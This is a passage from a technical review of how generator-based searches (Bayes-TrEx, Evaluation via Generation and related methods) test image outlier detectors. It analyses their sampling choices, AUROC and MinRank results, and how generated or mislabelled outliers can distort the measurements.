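If a detector's score is f(x) = 1 − c(x) and c* = 1, the squared distance in the table is f², so Bayes-TrEx favours inputs with low detector scores, as the adversarial distribution does. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the highest confidence in any class, while Bayes-TrEx needs a separate run for each class.

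### What the prior does

Bayes-TrEx runs its Markov chain on a GAN's latent codes, whose density is known, and uses that density as the prior. For the MNIST generators, it is a standard Gaussian, proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2). The GAN's density over images can't be computed because, as *Outsourced diffusion sampling* (2025) explains, the generator is not invertible and its outputs may not cover the whole image space.

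How strongly the prior favours typical codes depends on σ. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the density by e², or about 7.4, and the prior cancels this gain if ‖z‖² grows by 4. That is a substantial restriction, because ‖z‖² averages only 5 for ordinary codes with five coordinates. But raising the confidence from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the density by e⁵⁰, which the prior cancels only if ‖z‖² grows by 100. If no typical code comes near the target, the chain will therefore settle on unusual ones, and the samples will be typical of the images that meet the target but not of the generator's images as a whole.

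The prior makes no difference for some generators. A standard Gaussian has the same density at every point of a sphere centred on the origin, so adding this prior would not change the distribution that Yoon and colleagues use for their StyleGAN2 codes. The prior matters for generators whose codes vary in length, or whose designer made some scenes more common than others.

A prior helps a tester find failures that are likely in use, but a tester looking for the worst failure should not neglect a code just because it is rare.

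### Classes the classifier never saw

Booth and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CLEVR (computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders). For CLEVR, they drew 500 samples with random-walk Metropolis, which took about half an hour at 3.75 seconds per step. For the other two, they drew 2,000 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On one graphics card, a run took about 39 minutes for MNIST, at 1.18 seconds per step, and about 65 minutes for Fashion-MNIST, at 1.96 seconds per step.

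The experiment closest to a test of an outlier detector uses a generator trained only on classes missing from the classifier's training data. For MNIST, the classifier was trained on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the generator, a GAN, on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the GAN works as intended, all its images are outliers for the classifier. The sampler still found images that the classifier assigned to each of its five digits with confidence near 1. For images classified as a 6, the paper's summary gives an average confidence of 1.00, but a more detailed table in its appendix gives 0.989.

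For Fashion-MNIST, the classifier was trained on pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and the GAN produced T-shirts, trousers, coats, sneakers and bags. Some of the errors are understandable, such as sneakers classified as sandals or ankle boots. But the classifier also classified bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots with high confidence.

The CLEVR version is a less clean test because its scenes still contained familiar shapes. The experimenters removed the target shape and added cones, which the classifier had never seen. The classifier's average confidence that a scene contained one cylinder was 0.96, although the scenes contained none. When the target shape was a cube, heat maps of the pixels that most affected the classifier's answer confirmed that it was mistaking cones for cubes. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of about 60 percent.

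In a related experiment, the generator left out one of the classifier's classes, and the sampling targeted inputs that the classifier would assign to that class with high confidence. The table gives the range of average confidences across the target classes, both for this experiment and for a control in which the generator made all classes.

| Generator produces | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
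| All classes | 0.998–0.999 | 0.983–0.999 | 0.892–0.943 |
| All known classes except the target | 0.953–0.990 | 0.886–0.971, one failure | 0.545–0.972 |
| Unseen classes (for CLEVR, mixed with known ones) | 0.976–0.995 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.921–0.983 |

These averages cover only images that the sampler selected for their high confidence, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are. If only one in 10,000 generated 4s were classified as a 9 with high confidence, a successful run would still produce an average near 1. To estimate the frequency, the tester would have to draw codes from the prior and count how many produce such images.

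A generator trained on 4s may also draw one with a closed top, which most people would read as a 9, and the classifier would be right to call it that. For MNIST, Booth and colleagues saw few confusions that looked reasonable, which counts against this explanation for most of the images. A vote like the one Song and colleagues held would measure how often the generator draws the wrong digit.

As a baseline, Booth and colleagues searched the ordinary test sets for mistakes made with at least 85 percent confidence. They found 84 among 10,000 MNIST images, but 60 of these had the wrong label in the dataset and only 24 were real errors. The sampler clearly supplies more examples than that, but random draws from the same generator would have been a stronger baseline. The generator has only five latent coordinates, and a graphics card can generate and classify far more than 10,000 small images in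 39 minutes.

### When the sampler finds nothing

Booth and colleagues also looked for images on which the classifier is undecided between two classes. Here the sampler takes two noisy readings. The first is the difference between the two classes' confidences, which should be 0. The second is the margin by which the smaller of the two exceeds the confidence in every other class, which should be 0.5. Their generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that learns to turn Gaussian codes into images. VAE images tend to be blurry.

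The sampler found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of classes in MNIST and 28 in Fashion-MNIST. The test sets contained them for only 10 and 12 pairs, respectively. The sampler found no ambiguous images for the MNIST digits 0 and 7, for example, which look very different.

The sampler rarely succeeded when a GAN replaced the VAE. GAN runs in an earlier paper by the same authors had the same problem, ending with fewer than ten distinct codes. Bayes-TrEx suggests that a GAN's latent space may be hard for MCMC to explore, or that the classifier may rarely be uncertain about images as sharp as a GAN's.

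To decide between these explanations, Booth and colleagues trained a new classifier to give equal confidence to 0 and 1 for every image of a 0, to 1 and 2 for every image of a 1, and so on. With this classifier and the same GAN, sampling succeeded for all ten pairs. They conclude that the original classifier was too confident about sharp images and that the GAN was not the obstacle.

The experiment shows that a chain can move through this GAN's latent space, but on a much easier task. Every ordinary 0 now met the target for the pair 0 and 1, so about a tenth of the generator's output qualified. Far fewer images meet the target with the original classifier, but some may exist, because small changes in the latent code change the image and the confidence gradually. On any path from a 1 to a 7, the most probable class must change somewhere, and there the two highest confidences are equal, though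 not necessarily 0.5.

Such a region can be extremely thin. Suppose the confidence in a 7 rises from 0.05 to 0.95 along a logistic curve over a distance of 0.006 in the latent space. The stretch where it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is then only about 0.0004 long. On either side of the rise the confidence hardly changes, so the chain has almost no slope to follow. A classifier whose confidence is nearly always close to 0 or 1 therefore makes the GAN hard to sample, so the two explanations are not really alternatives.

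Work on reconstructing images from noisy measurements supports this reading. It also samples latent codes from a prior multiplied by a penalty for missing the target, and the measurement noise corresponds to σ. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) ran a Metropolis-type chain in the latent space of an MNIST GAN. The chain mixed well in its example but converged more slowly when the noise was low. In *Solution of Physics-based Bayesian Inverse Problems with Deep Generative Priors* (2021), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was much more efficient in a GAN's latent space than in the original space, which had about 20 times as many dimensions. So a GAN can make sampling easier, as long as the target is not too narrow.

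Booth and colleagues say their method is limited to generators with low-dimensional latent spaces, because MCMC in high-dimensional ones is an open problem.

### Choosing the width, and measuring how common a confidence is

The width of 0.05 was chosen by hand. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same authors, extends the method to robots and proposes a rule for choosing the width. It samples situations in which a robot's controller shows a chosen behaviour, such as a jerky movement. The tester picks a share α, for example 1 percent, and sets σ so that the behaviour falls within √3 × σ of the target in that share of ordinary situations. (A uniform distribution with standard deviation σ extends √3 × σ to either side of its mean.) Unlike a fixed temperature, this rule gives a result that does not depend on the units of measurement. But the tester has to estimate the share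 from ordinary runs, which give no guidance on σ if the failure is too rare to appear in any of them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared sampling with running many random situations and keeping the most extreme ones. Theatter approach missed important patterns when they ran too few situations, and kept only cases close to the single most extreme one when they ran too many. Using their sampler, they found that a controller trained on demonstrations mostly steered to the left of obstacles, and many independent restarts gave the same result.

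*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a different Monte Carlo method to estimate the distribution of a network's outputs over all possible inputs. This shows how much of the input space produces a given output, which neither of the previous methods measures. Because it uses no generator and no prior, nearly all the images it counts are meaningless to a person. In one two-class task, both networks tested gave most of these images very negative outputs, which means that both networks assigned most of them to the same class with high confidence.

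## Evaluation via Generation: a test of fourteen detectors

Booth and colleagues designed Bayes-TrEx to examine one classifier at a time. Evaluation via Generation (EvG) uses a similar search to compare outlier detectors. It tests every detector with the same generators and the same number of steps, and produces an AUROC that can be compared with the usual one. Yoon and colleagues released EvG as a preprint in August 2022. An earlier version, from September 2021, is titled *Adversarial Distributions Against Out-of-Distribution Detectors*.

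Seven of the detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested have an ordinary AUROC between 0.989 and 0.998 on the usual test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The researchers wanted to know whether these detectors also perform similarly on house numbers outside the SVHN test set. They repeated the tests with CelebA's celebrity faces as outliers, cropping each face to 140 by 140 pixels and shrinking it to 32 by 32.

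They call a detector weak if its AUROC on SVHN is close to 0 and strong if it is above 0.9. They included a strong detector only if they could reproduce its published performance and its code was public and written in PyTorch, a neural network library. They mention 13 detectors, ten of them strong, but report results for 14, eleven of them strong.

### Three ways to vary an outlier

EvG uses three variation models. Two of them take a real test image and alter it without changing what it shows.

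The affine model has five latent coordinates that control the geometry of the image. It rotates the image by up to 45 degrees either way, shifts it by up to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, scales it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5, and shears it by up to 30 degrees. These are large changes for an image 32 pixels wide. By default, TorchVision, the library that performs the transformations, fills the uncovered area with black. A shift of 10 pixels along both axes then leaves more than half of the image black, so a detector may be reacting to the black area rather than to the position of the digit.

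The colour model has four latent coordinates, which control brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It multiplies brightness and contrast by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and saturation by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 gives a grey image. It rotates the hue by up to half a circle in either direction, which covers the whole colour wheel. It can therefore turn the blue wall behind the white 7 green, but any other colours in the picture rotate by the same amount.

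The GAN model generates images from latent codes instead of starting from a test image. For each outlier dataset, Yoon and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 generator whose latent codes are points on a sphere of radius 1 in 64 dimensions. Training the two generators took 24 hours on two graphics cards. Unlike the other two models, the GAN model can combine a digit, a font and a background that never occurred together in the dataset.

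### The search and its cost

Each search is a Metropolis-Hastings chain that starts from a random latent code. The tester rescales each detector's scores on inliers, then sets the temperature to 1 for every detector. Each proposal adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. After 2,000 steps, the tester keeps the image with the lowest score.

Yoon and colleagues run 5,000 chains for each detector, variation model and outlier dataset. Each chain transforms a different test image in the affine and colour models, while all chains search the same sphere in the GAN model. The 5,000 resulting images replace the outlier test set, and the AUROC compares their scores with those of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

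In the appendix, the tester keeps the last state of the chain instead of the one with the lowest score. The published numbers probably come from keeping the lowest score, because the main text twice describes the search that way and one of its measures makes no sense otherwise.

A full set of chains produces ten million images, and the detector has to score every one. On the graphics card used for timing, Outlier Exposure scores 10,000 images in 1.8 seconds, so it would need half an hour for the full set. CSI takes 267 seconds per 10,000 images and would need about 74 hours, or more than 18 days for all six combinations of three variation models and two outlier datasets. These times exclude generating the images. Yoon and colleagues dropped one detector, Likelihood Regret, because it scores images one at a time and was too slow for the search.

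For comparison, Evaluation via Generation (EvG) also reports a norm-ball attack with changes of at most 0.01. The attack takes 20,000 steps and uses only the detector's scores, and the paper acknowledges that it should be weaker than an attack that follows the gradient. If each step changes one value, the attack visits each of the 3,072 values only six or seven times. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argued in 2022 that many defended detectors had seemed robust only because the perturbations were too small or the attacks too weak. They used a gradient-based attack with changes of up to 8/255, about three times the limit in EvG. The norm-ball results in EvG are therefore best read as upper limits on a detector's robustness.

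### Results

Yoon and colleagues first checked the method on the three weak detectors, Glow, PixelCNN++ and a plain autoencoder. Earlier work had shown that these detectors misclassify blurry and nearly uniform images as inliers, and the chains found such images. On SVHN, the ordinary AUROCs are already below 0.1, so they can't fall much further. CelebA is a better check because the three detectors start with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. The GAN search lowers these to between 0.01 and 0.05.

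The table shows six of the strong detectors. CSI measures distances between features that a network learned without class labels. Outlier Exposure (OE) and ATOM are classifiers that also train on auxiliary outliers, and ATOM's training includes slightly altered images. GOOD (2020) is a classifier with proven limits on its confidence near an outlier. MD is the tuned Mahalanobis detector, and NAE is an autoencoder that trains on its own mistakes.

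| Detector | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, norm ball | SVHN, affine | SVHN, colour | SVHN, GAN | CelebA, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.484 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.771 |
| MD | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.046 |
| GOOD (2020) | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 | 0.570 |
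| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.098 |

The first four detectors differ by only 0.005 on the ordinary test images but by more than 0.7 in the GAN search on SVHN. The ordinary test set therefore does not show the difference in quality between them.

A detector that resists small changes can still fail on large ones. The norm-ball attack hardly affects ATOM's score, but the GAN search lowers it to 0.616. CSI does better in the GAN search (0.893) than under the norm-ball attack (0.630). The classifiers GOOD (2020), ACET and CEDA come from work on robustness to small changes, but under the affine model their AUROCs on SVHN are 0.565, 0.753 and 0.636. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI does well on affine and colour changes because its training uses similar transformations. If so, CSI's results in those two columns partly measure how closely the test resembles the training.

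Evaluation via Generation also concludes that a detector is very unlikely to withstand norm-ball attacks unless its training includes them. NAE is an exception in the paper's own results. It has no such training, yet it keeps an AUROC of 0.900 on SVHN, above GOOD (2020), CEDA and ROWL, another adversarially trained detector. This attack may have failed to find NAE's weak spots, so a stronger one might remove the exception.

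No detector is best overall. CSI does best on SVHN but reaches only 0.890 on ordinary CelebA faces, compared with 0.998 for ATOM and 0.992 for OE. In the GAN search on CelebA, CSI drops below 0.5, which means that the faces sampled by its Markov chains get a lower outlier score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph more often than not.

### What kinds of image get through

An engineer can sometimes see what to repair from the images a detector accepts, but not from its AUROC. For example, MD accepts pink and cyan images with high confidence. This is consistent with its results under the colour model, where it has the lowest AUROC of the strong detectors on both datasets, 0.484 on SVHN and 0.064 on CelebA. The chain found this weakness just by recolouring the test images. Tuning on SVHN did not prevent it, presumably because the 1,000 tuning images had ordinary colours.

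Among the generated images, ACET tends to accept faces with a certain expression. SSD, which like CSI uses features learned without labels, repeatedly accepts images of white women with blond hair. These observations come from looking at the worst images. Showing that a detector favours such faces would require comparing their share among the accepted images with their share among the generator's ordinary outputs, since a generator trained on celebrities may produce many of them anyway.

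Yoon and colleagues also tested each detector on the worst images found for every other detector. NAE and MD accepted many images from searches that had targeted other detectors. Failures also transferred more readily between detectors of a similar design, such as GOOD (2020), ACET, CEDA and OE, which share the same classifier structure. That structure may not be the only reason, since all four were also trained on the same auxiliary dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, and may have the same gaps as a result.

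OE and CSI, which work on different principles, detected each other's worst images. This suggests a simple defence of rejecting an image if either detector rejects it. However, each search targeted only one detector. A fair test of the pair would run the chain on the higher of the two rescaled scores, so that an image scores low only if both detectors accept it. Latent codes that fool both may be rare, but the transfer experiment can't show that there are none.

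### MinRank

The AUROC averages over 5,000 chains, so it can fail to show how low the lowest-scoring outlier scored. For the GAN model, Yoon and colleagues therefore also report MinRank, the number of CIFAR-10 test images that score lower than that outlier. With 10,000 test images, MinRank ranges from 0, where the detector scores an outlier as more normal than every inlier, to 10,000, where every outlier scores above every inlier.

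For CSI on SVHN, the MinRank in the GAN search is 6,866. A threshold low enough to reject the worst house number would also reject 3,134 inliers, or 31 percent. Even on the ordinary SVHN images, CSI has a MinRank of only 8,208. Its AUROC on them is 0.998, but a threshold that rejects all of them also rejects about 18 percent of the inliers.

The highest MinRank of any detector on SVHN is 8,208. At the common threshold that rejects 5 percent of inliers, a detector accepts any outlier with a rank below 9,500. Even without any search, every detector in the test therefore accepts at least one ordinary house number at this threshold.

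MinRank and AUROC can rank detectors differently. In the GAN search on CelebA, CEDA's AUROC is 0.636 and GOOD (2020)'s is 0.570, so CEDA does slightly better on the average chain. But GOOD (2020) has an average MinRank of 1,720, while CEDA's is 0 in all five runs, which means that in each run CEDA accepts at least one image with more confidence than any real CIFAR-10 photograph. The standard test does not reveal this failure, because CEDA's MinRank on ordinary faces is 3,200.

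The spread across the five runs, each of 1,000 chains, gives some idea of how thorough the search is. All five runs explore the same generator, so if each had found its global minimum, the ranks would be equal. But ATOM's average rank on CelebA is 1,240 with a standard error of 298, which for five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 670. ROWL's average rank on SVHN is 260, with a standard error of 179. Even two million images are therefore not always enough to find the worst one.

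SNGP, a classifier designed to keep track of distances between inputs, has a MinRank of 8 on ordinary CelebA faces and an average MinRank of 13 in the GAN search. At least one real face therefore scores lower than all two million generated faces in a typical run. The generator may be unable to produce that face, so this does not prove that the chains missed the minimum of the variation model. But it is a good reason to report results on the ordinary test images alongside those from the search.

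### The lowest of 2,000

Each image used to compute MD's AUROC of 0.169 is the lowest-scoring of the 2,000 generated house numbers that one chain tried. The chain accepts every proposal that scores lower than its current state, so it cannot pass over the lowest. The AUROC is the probability that an image selected this way scores higher than a random inlier, so it does not show that MD fails on most generated house numbers.

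Suppose that a detector accepts only one in 1,000 of a generator's images. Among 2,000 independent random images, the probability of at least one accepted image is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

Although the detector rejects 99.9 percent of the generator's images, a tester who keeps the lowest-scoring image from each batch of 2,000 would get an accepted image 86 percent of the time, without using a Markov chain.

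A simple model shows how strongly selection can affect the AUROC. Let the inlier scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outlier scores be normal with standard deviation s and a mean chosen so that the ordinary AUROC is 0.998, as for CSI on SVHN. The lowest of 2,000 random outlier scores is on average about 3.4s below that mean.

The chain targets the adversarial distribution, which multiplies the density of each outlier score by exp(−score/T). If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this lowers their mean by s²/T and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. At T = 1, the mean falls by s², or s standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes an ideal chain whose 2,000 states are independent draws from the adversarial distribution. A real chain would usually do worse because its successive states resemble each other.

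| Standard deviation of outlier scores | AUROC, ordinary outliers | AUROC, lowest of 2,000 random draws | AUROC, lowest of 2,000 from an ideal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.36 | below 0.001 |

In these examples, random draws alone lower the AUROC from 0.998 to between 0.36 and 0.93. Of the seven detectors with an ordinary AUROC of at least 0.989 on SVHN, six have a GAN result within that range, and only MD falls below it. A fall of this size is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the chains achieved more than random draws would have. Random draws might still have done less well than the chains, because real scores need not follow a normal distribution.

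Yoon and colleagues do not make that comparison. They compare the chain only with coordinate descent, and only in the affine model. They also do not report the AUROC for random StyleGAN2 images, which would separate the effect of replacing real images with generated ones from the effect of the search. Neither baseline would take much compute, since scoring ten million random codes takes no more runs of the detector than the chains do.

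How far a detector's AUROC falls also depends on where it starts. NAE falls from 0.935 to 0.005, while CSI falls from 0.998 to 0.893. If the outlier scores have a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary AUROC of 0.935 means that about 1.6 percent of random outliers score below the average inlier, or about 32 in a batch of 2,000. With an ordinary AUROC of 0.998, only about one outlier in 40,000 scores that low, so most batches contain none. In this model, choosing the lowest-scoring of 2,000 random outliers would be enough to give a detector like NAE an AUROC of about 0.11.

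The results are therefore more useful for comparing detectors with the same ordinary AUROC than for estimating how often each one fails. OE and CSI start within 0.001 of each other on SVHN, but after the same selection from 2,000 images they end at 0.620 and 0.893. CSI evidently has fewer or less extreme failures among these house numbers, whether or not the chain was a good way to find them.

The affine and colour results have a more direct meaning because each chain stays with one test image. GOOD (2020) has an affine AUROC of 0.565, which means that the most deceptive of 2,000 rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared versions of a house number scores higher than a random inlier only slightly more than half the time. Random draws might do nearly as well as a chain here too, because 2,000 points are enough for a grid with more than four values per coordinate in the five dimensions of the affine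 model, and more than six in the four dimensions of the colour model.

### Long steps on a small sphere

A proposal width of 0.1 produces a large step in the GAN model because it applies to each of the 64 coordinates. The whole step has a length of about 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, on a sphere of radius 1. A Gaussian step almost always leaves the surface of the sphere, so the program must bring the new code back, presumably by rescaling it to length 1. In 64 dimensions, a random step is nearly at right angles to the line from the centre to the current code, so after rescaling the code has moved through an angle of about 39 degrees.

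Two random points on this sphere are typically about 90 degrees apart, so one accepted step covers a good part of the distance to an unrelated image. If the accepted steps have no preferred direction, the chain is about 73 degrees from its starting point after five steps and about 85 degrees after ten, by which time its position is almost independent of where it started.

Long steps can jump over narrow ridges, so the chain is less likely to spend the whole run in one poor valley. But once it has found a low score, nearly every proposal leads far away from the code that produced it, so the chain can't make the small adjustments needed to reach the bottom of a narrow valley. It behaves somewhat like a random search with some preference for codes near those that scored low.

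Yoon and colleagues keep the width at 0.1 throughout. A chain with a width of 0.01 would turn the code by less than 5 degrees per step, and could start from the lowest-scoring image of an earlier run and search nearby for lower scores. The scatter of the MinRank values suggests that lower scores remain to be found, at least for ATOM and ROWL. The worst-case scores that EvG reports are therefore upper limits on the lowest score in the generator, and a better-tuned search could give every detector a worse result.

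### Images that look like noise

Some chains ended at codes for which StyleGAN2 produced noise instead of a house number or a face. Yoon and colleagues never saw this when they sampled the generator in the ordinary way. They found no way to prevent it, but they kept the noise images because noise is also outside the CIFAR-10 distribution.

That reply is right by the definition of an outlier. A detector that accepts noise has failed, and an engineer would want to know. But the GAN model was meant to test detectors on natural variations of an outlier, rather than the meaningless patterns of a norm-ball attack. If the worst image for a detector is noise, that image doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar house numbers. The paper doesn't report how many such images there are for each detector, so a reader can't tell how much they contribute to the AUROCs or whether they account for a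 MinRank of 0.

A simple remedy would be to report the results twice, once with all the images and once without those that people judge to be noise. The prior that Booth and colleagues use would not help here, because it makes no difference when all the codes lie on one sphere.

The noise could also show that the chains do more than random drawing, by following the scores to places where random draws don't go, but this depends on how rarely the generator makes noise from random codes. If noise occurs once in 100,000 draws, someone who looks at a few hundred random images will probably see none. Ten million random draws would still contain about 100 such images, and a detector that prefers noise would rank them at the top.

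### The choice of outliers and the age of the detectors

The tester still has to choose the outlier dataset. EvG can generate house numbers similar to those in SVHN but missing from it, and likewise faces for CelebA, but it won't generate cats unless the tester trains a generator on cats. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that every existing test of outlier detectors shares it. They add that even a perfect result under EvG would not guarantee that a detector rejects all possible outliers. Their results support this, since CSI performs far better than the other detectors on SVHN but worse than several of them on CelebA.

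Another limitation is that the test uses images of only 32 by 32 pixels. At this size a StyleGAN2 generator is easy to train, and most detectors score thousands of images per second. Larger images contain more detail for a detector to use, but also more ways to vary an outlier, so detectors could do better or worse on them. Yoon and colleagues expect the method to improve as generators produce more varied and realistic data. They also suggest applying it to sounds and to robot collisions, where real outliers are hard to collect. Better generators would not reduce the number of detector runs, however, and each run takes more computation on a larger image.

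The detectors date from 2022 or earlier. Yoon and colleagues planned to add one based on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and to keep a public leaderboard up to date. They suspected that the transformer would fail too, citing *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022), in which small, targeted pixel changes easily made even the strongest detectors of the time mistake an outlier for an inlier, or the reverse. This support is only indirect, because in the EvG results a detector's AUROC under small pixel changes is a poor guide to its AUROC in the GAN search, as ATOM and CSI show.

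No one seems to have published a test of newer detectors with EvG. Later robustness tests have mostly attacked the image directly. For example, *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) attacked 16 post-hoc detectors, which engineers can add to a classifier without retraining it. Whether such detectors would survive a search through a generator remains untested, and EvG's 2022 ranking should not be carried over to them.

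## Fixed generated test sets, and whether a generated image is an outlier

Evaluation via Generation runs a new search for every detector. A tester can instead generate one set of outliers and test all the detectors on it, as Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) do in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their generator learns from the inliers and never receives the score of the detector under test. Its outliers can resemble the inliers much more closely than house numbers resemble animals. But the closer the images come to the inliers, the harder it is to be sure they are outliers.

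### Near and shifted images

Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish how alike two images look (perceptual similarity) from whether they show the same kind of thing (semantic similarity). A near outlier looks like the training images but belongs to none of their classes, while a shifted image looks different from them but still belongs to one of those classes.

To measure perceptual distance, they feed two images to a trained network and add up the squared differences between its activations in several layers. For semantic distance, they use an ensemble of classifiers with different architectures, all trained on the inliers, and measure how much the classifiers disagree:

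disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

H is the entropy of a set of class probabilities. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and largest if all classes are equally likely. Suppose that, for the same image, one classifier gives cat a probability of 1 and another gives dog a probability of 1. Their average prediction is half cat and half dog, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0. The disagreement is the difference, 0.69. If both classifiers give cat and dog equal probability, the average and the separate predictions all have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0. Classifiers tend to disagree on images from classes they weren't trained on, so Mukhoti and colleagues take high disagreement as a sign of an outlier.

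For the near outliers, they train a GAN on the inliers and add two terms to the generator's loss:

loss = usual GAN loss + λ_p × perceptual distance from the inliers − λ_s × disagreement.

The positive constants λ_p and λ_s set the weight of each term. After training, a filter keeps only images whose disagreement lies in a chosen range, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.2 to 0.6. Images below the range may be inliers, and images above it usually no longer resemble the inliers.

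The shifted images come from a network that transforms one image into another, using the same two terms with their signs reversed. These images test whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They are less useful for testing detectors, since a transformed dog is still a dog and the classifier should still recognise it.

The table shows how well the entropy of a classifier's prediction works as a detector score on the near outliers. The ImageNet results come from the published version of *Raising the Bar*, and the others come from its 2022 preprint. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, and ImageNet-O contains photographs from other ImageNet classes that had misled an earlier classifier.

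| Inliers | Classifier | Ordinary outliers | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0.989 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B-16 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.983 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.788 | 0.566 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | ImageNet-O | 0.892 | 0.806 |

The ensemble that shaped the CIFAR-10 images contained no vision transformer, so a shared architecture does not explain the drop in those rows.

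Models that did better on the near outliers generally also did better on the ordinary ones. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that one might therefore be able to assess a detector without real outliers. Their result is weak evidence for this, because their ImageNet models differ so much that almost any reasonable test would rank them similarly. With entropy as the score, the AUROC on ImageNet-O ranges from 0.53 for a ResNet-50 to 0.92 for a large vision transformer. By contrast, the search by Yoon and colleagues changed the ranking of detectors that had looked equally good.

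Many of the near outliers do not show a possible object. On ImageNet, they contain patches of the original class in the wrong order. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an outlier need not depict anything real. However, a detector's performance on a scrambled dog, or on the noise from some of Yoon and colleagues' chains, may poorly predict how it handles an unfamiliar animal.

### An average and a worst case

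The share of a fixed set of n outliers that the detector accepts estimates the probability that it accepts a random image from the same source. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the standard error of this estimate is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 images. More images make the estimate more precise but do not change its expected value.

A search estimates the lowest score that any image g(z) can get, and no comparable formula gives the remaining distance to the true minimum.

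The two tests can favour different detectors. Suppose detector A accepts 1 percent of a generator's images, all with scores just below the threshold, and detector B accepts only one in a million, but gives that image a lower score than any inlier. On a fixed set of 5,000 images, A would make about 50 mistakes and B almost certainly none. A thorough search, however, would find a much lower score for B than for A, and so would favour A.

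B is the better choice if outliers arrive by chance and resemble the generator's ordinary output. A may be better if someone is searching for inputs that get past the detector, because a slightly lower threshold would remove all of A's failures, but no usable threshold would remove B's.

A fixed set measures how often a detector accepts outliers from a given source, while a search tests whether the source contains an outlier that the detector accepts and how low that outlier scores. The AUROC in Evaluation via Generation combines the two, since it averages over the lowest-scoring images of many chains.

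An average score also depends on where the images come from. Mukhoti and colleagues made their images difficult on purpose, so an AUROC of 0.870 on them does not predict how well a detector will perform in use. With a fixed set like theirs, researchers can test every detector on the same images, and scoring a set of 5,000 takes 5,000 detector runs instead of the ten million that Yoon and colleagues need. But designers can tune their detectors to a published set.

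### How a perfect detector can fail the search

A generator trained on house numbers cannot easily produce a CIFAR-10 animal, so Yoon and colleagues can safely count the generator's realistic images as outliers. This is less safe for a generator trained on data closer to the inliers, because some of its images might be inliers themselves.

Suppose that the inliers include dogs and that the tester trains a generator on photographs of wolves. A few photographs of huskies were included by mistake, and one in 1,000 generated images shows a husky. The detector is perfect and gives every wolf a score of about 4 and every husky a score of about 0, like the other inliers. Its AUROC should be 1.

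On a random sample of the generator's images, the huskies barely affect the measured AUROC, which is 0.9995. Suppose the tester instead keeps the lowest-scoring image from each batch of 2,000. A batch contains two huskies on average, and 86 percent of batches contain at least one. Whenever a batch contains a husky, the tester keeps a husky. In a batch with k huskies, the lowest-scoring one scores higher than a random inlier with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives an AUROC of 0.43.

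A Markov chain makes the error larger. At T = 1, the adversarial distribution favours a husky over a wolf by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which raises the share of huskies from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. An ideal chain with 2,000 independent states includes about 100 huskies, and the AUROC falls to about 0.01. This looks like a severe failure, although the detector has classified every image correctly. A detector that misclassified every husky as a wolf would get an AUROC of 1.

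### Inliers in collections of outliers

Outlier sets made of real photographs also contain images that are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as an outlier for ImageNet-1k only if it contains no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the usual outlier sets and left out the unclear ones. Among the rest, an object from one of the classes appeared in 59.5 percent of the Places images, 57.0 percent of the Species images (plants, fungi and animals), 20.2 percent of the ImageNet-O images, and only 2.5 percent of the images in a set of iNaturalist plants.

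Some of these errors come from the choice of classes. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. Others come from incidental objects, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer correctly recognised oranges in the background, but the test counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker network missed the oranges and classified the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

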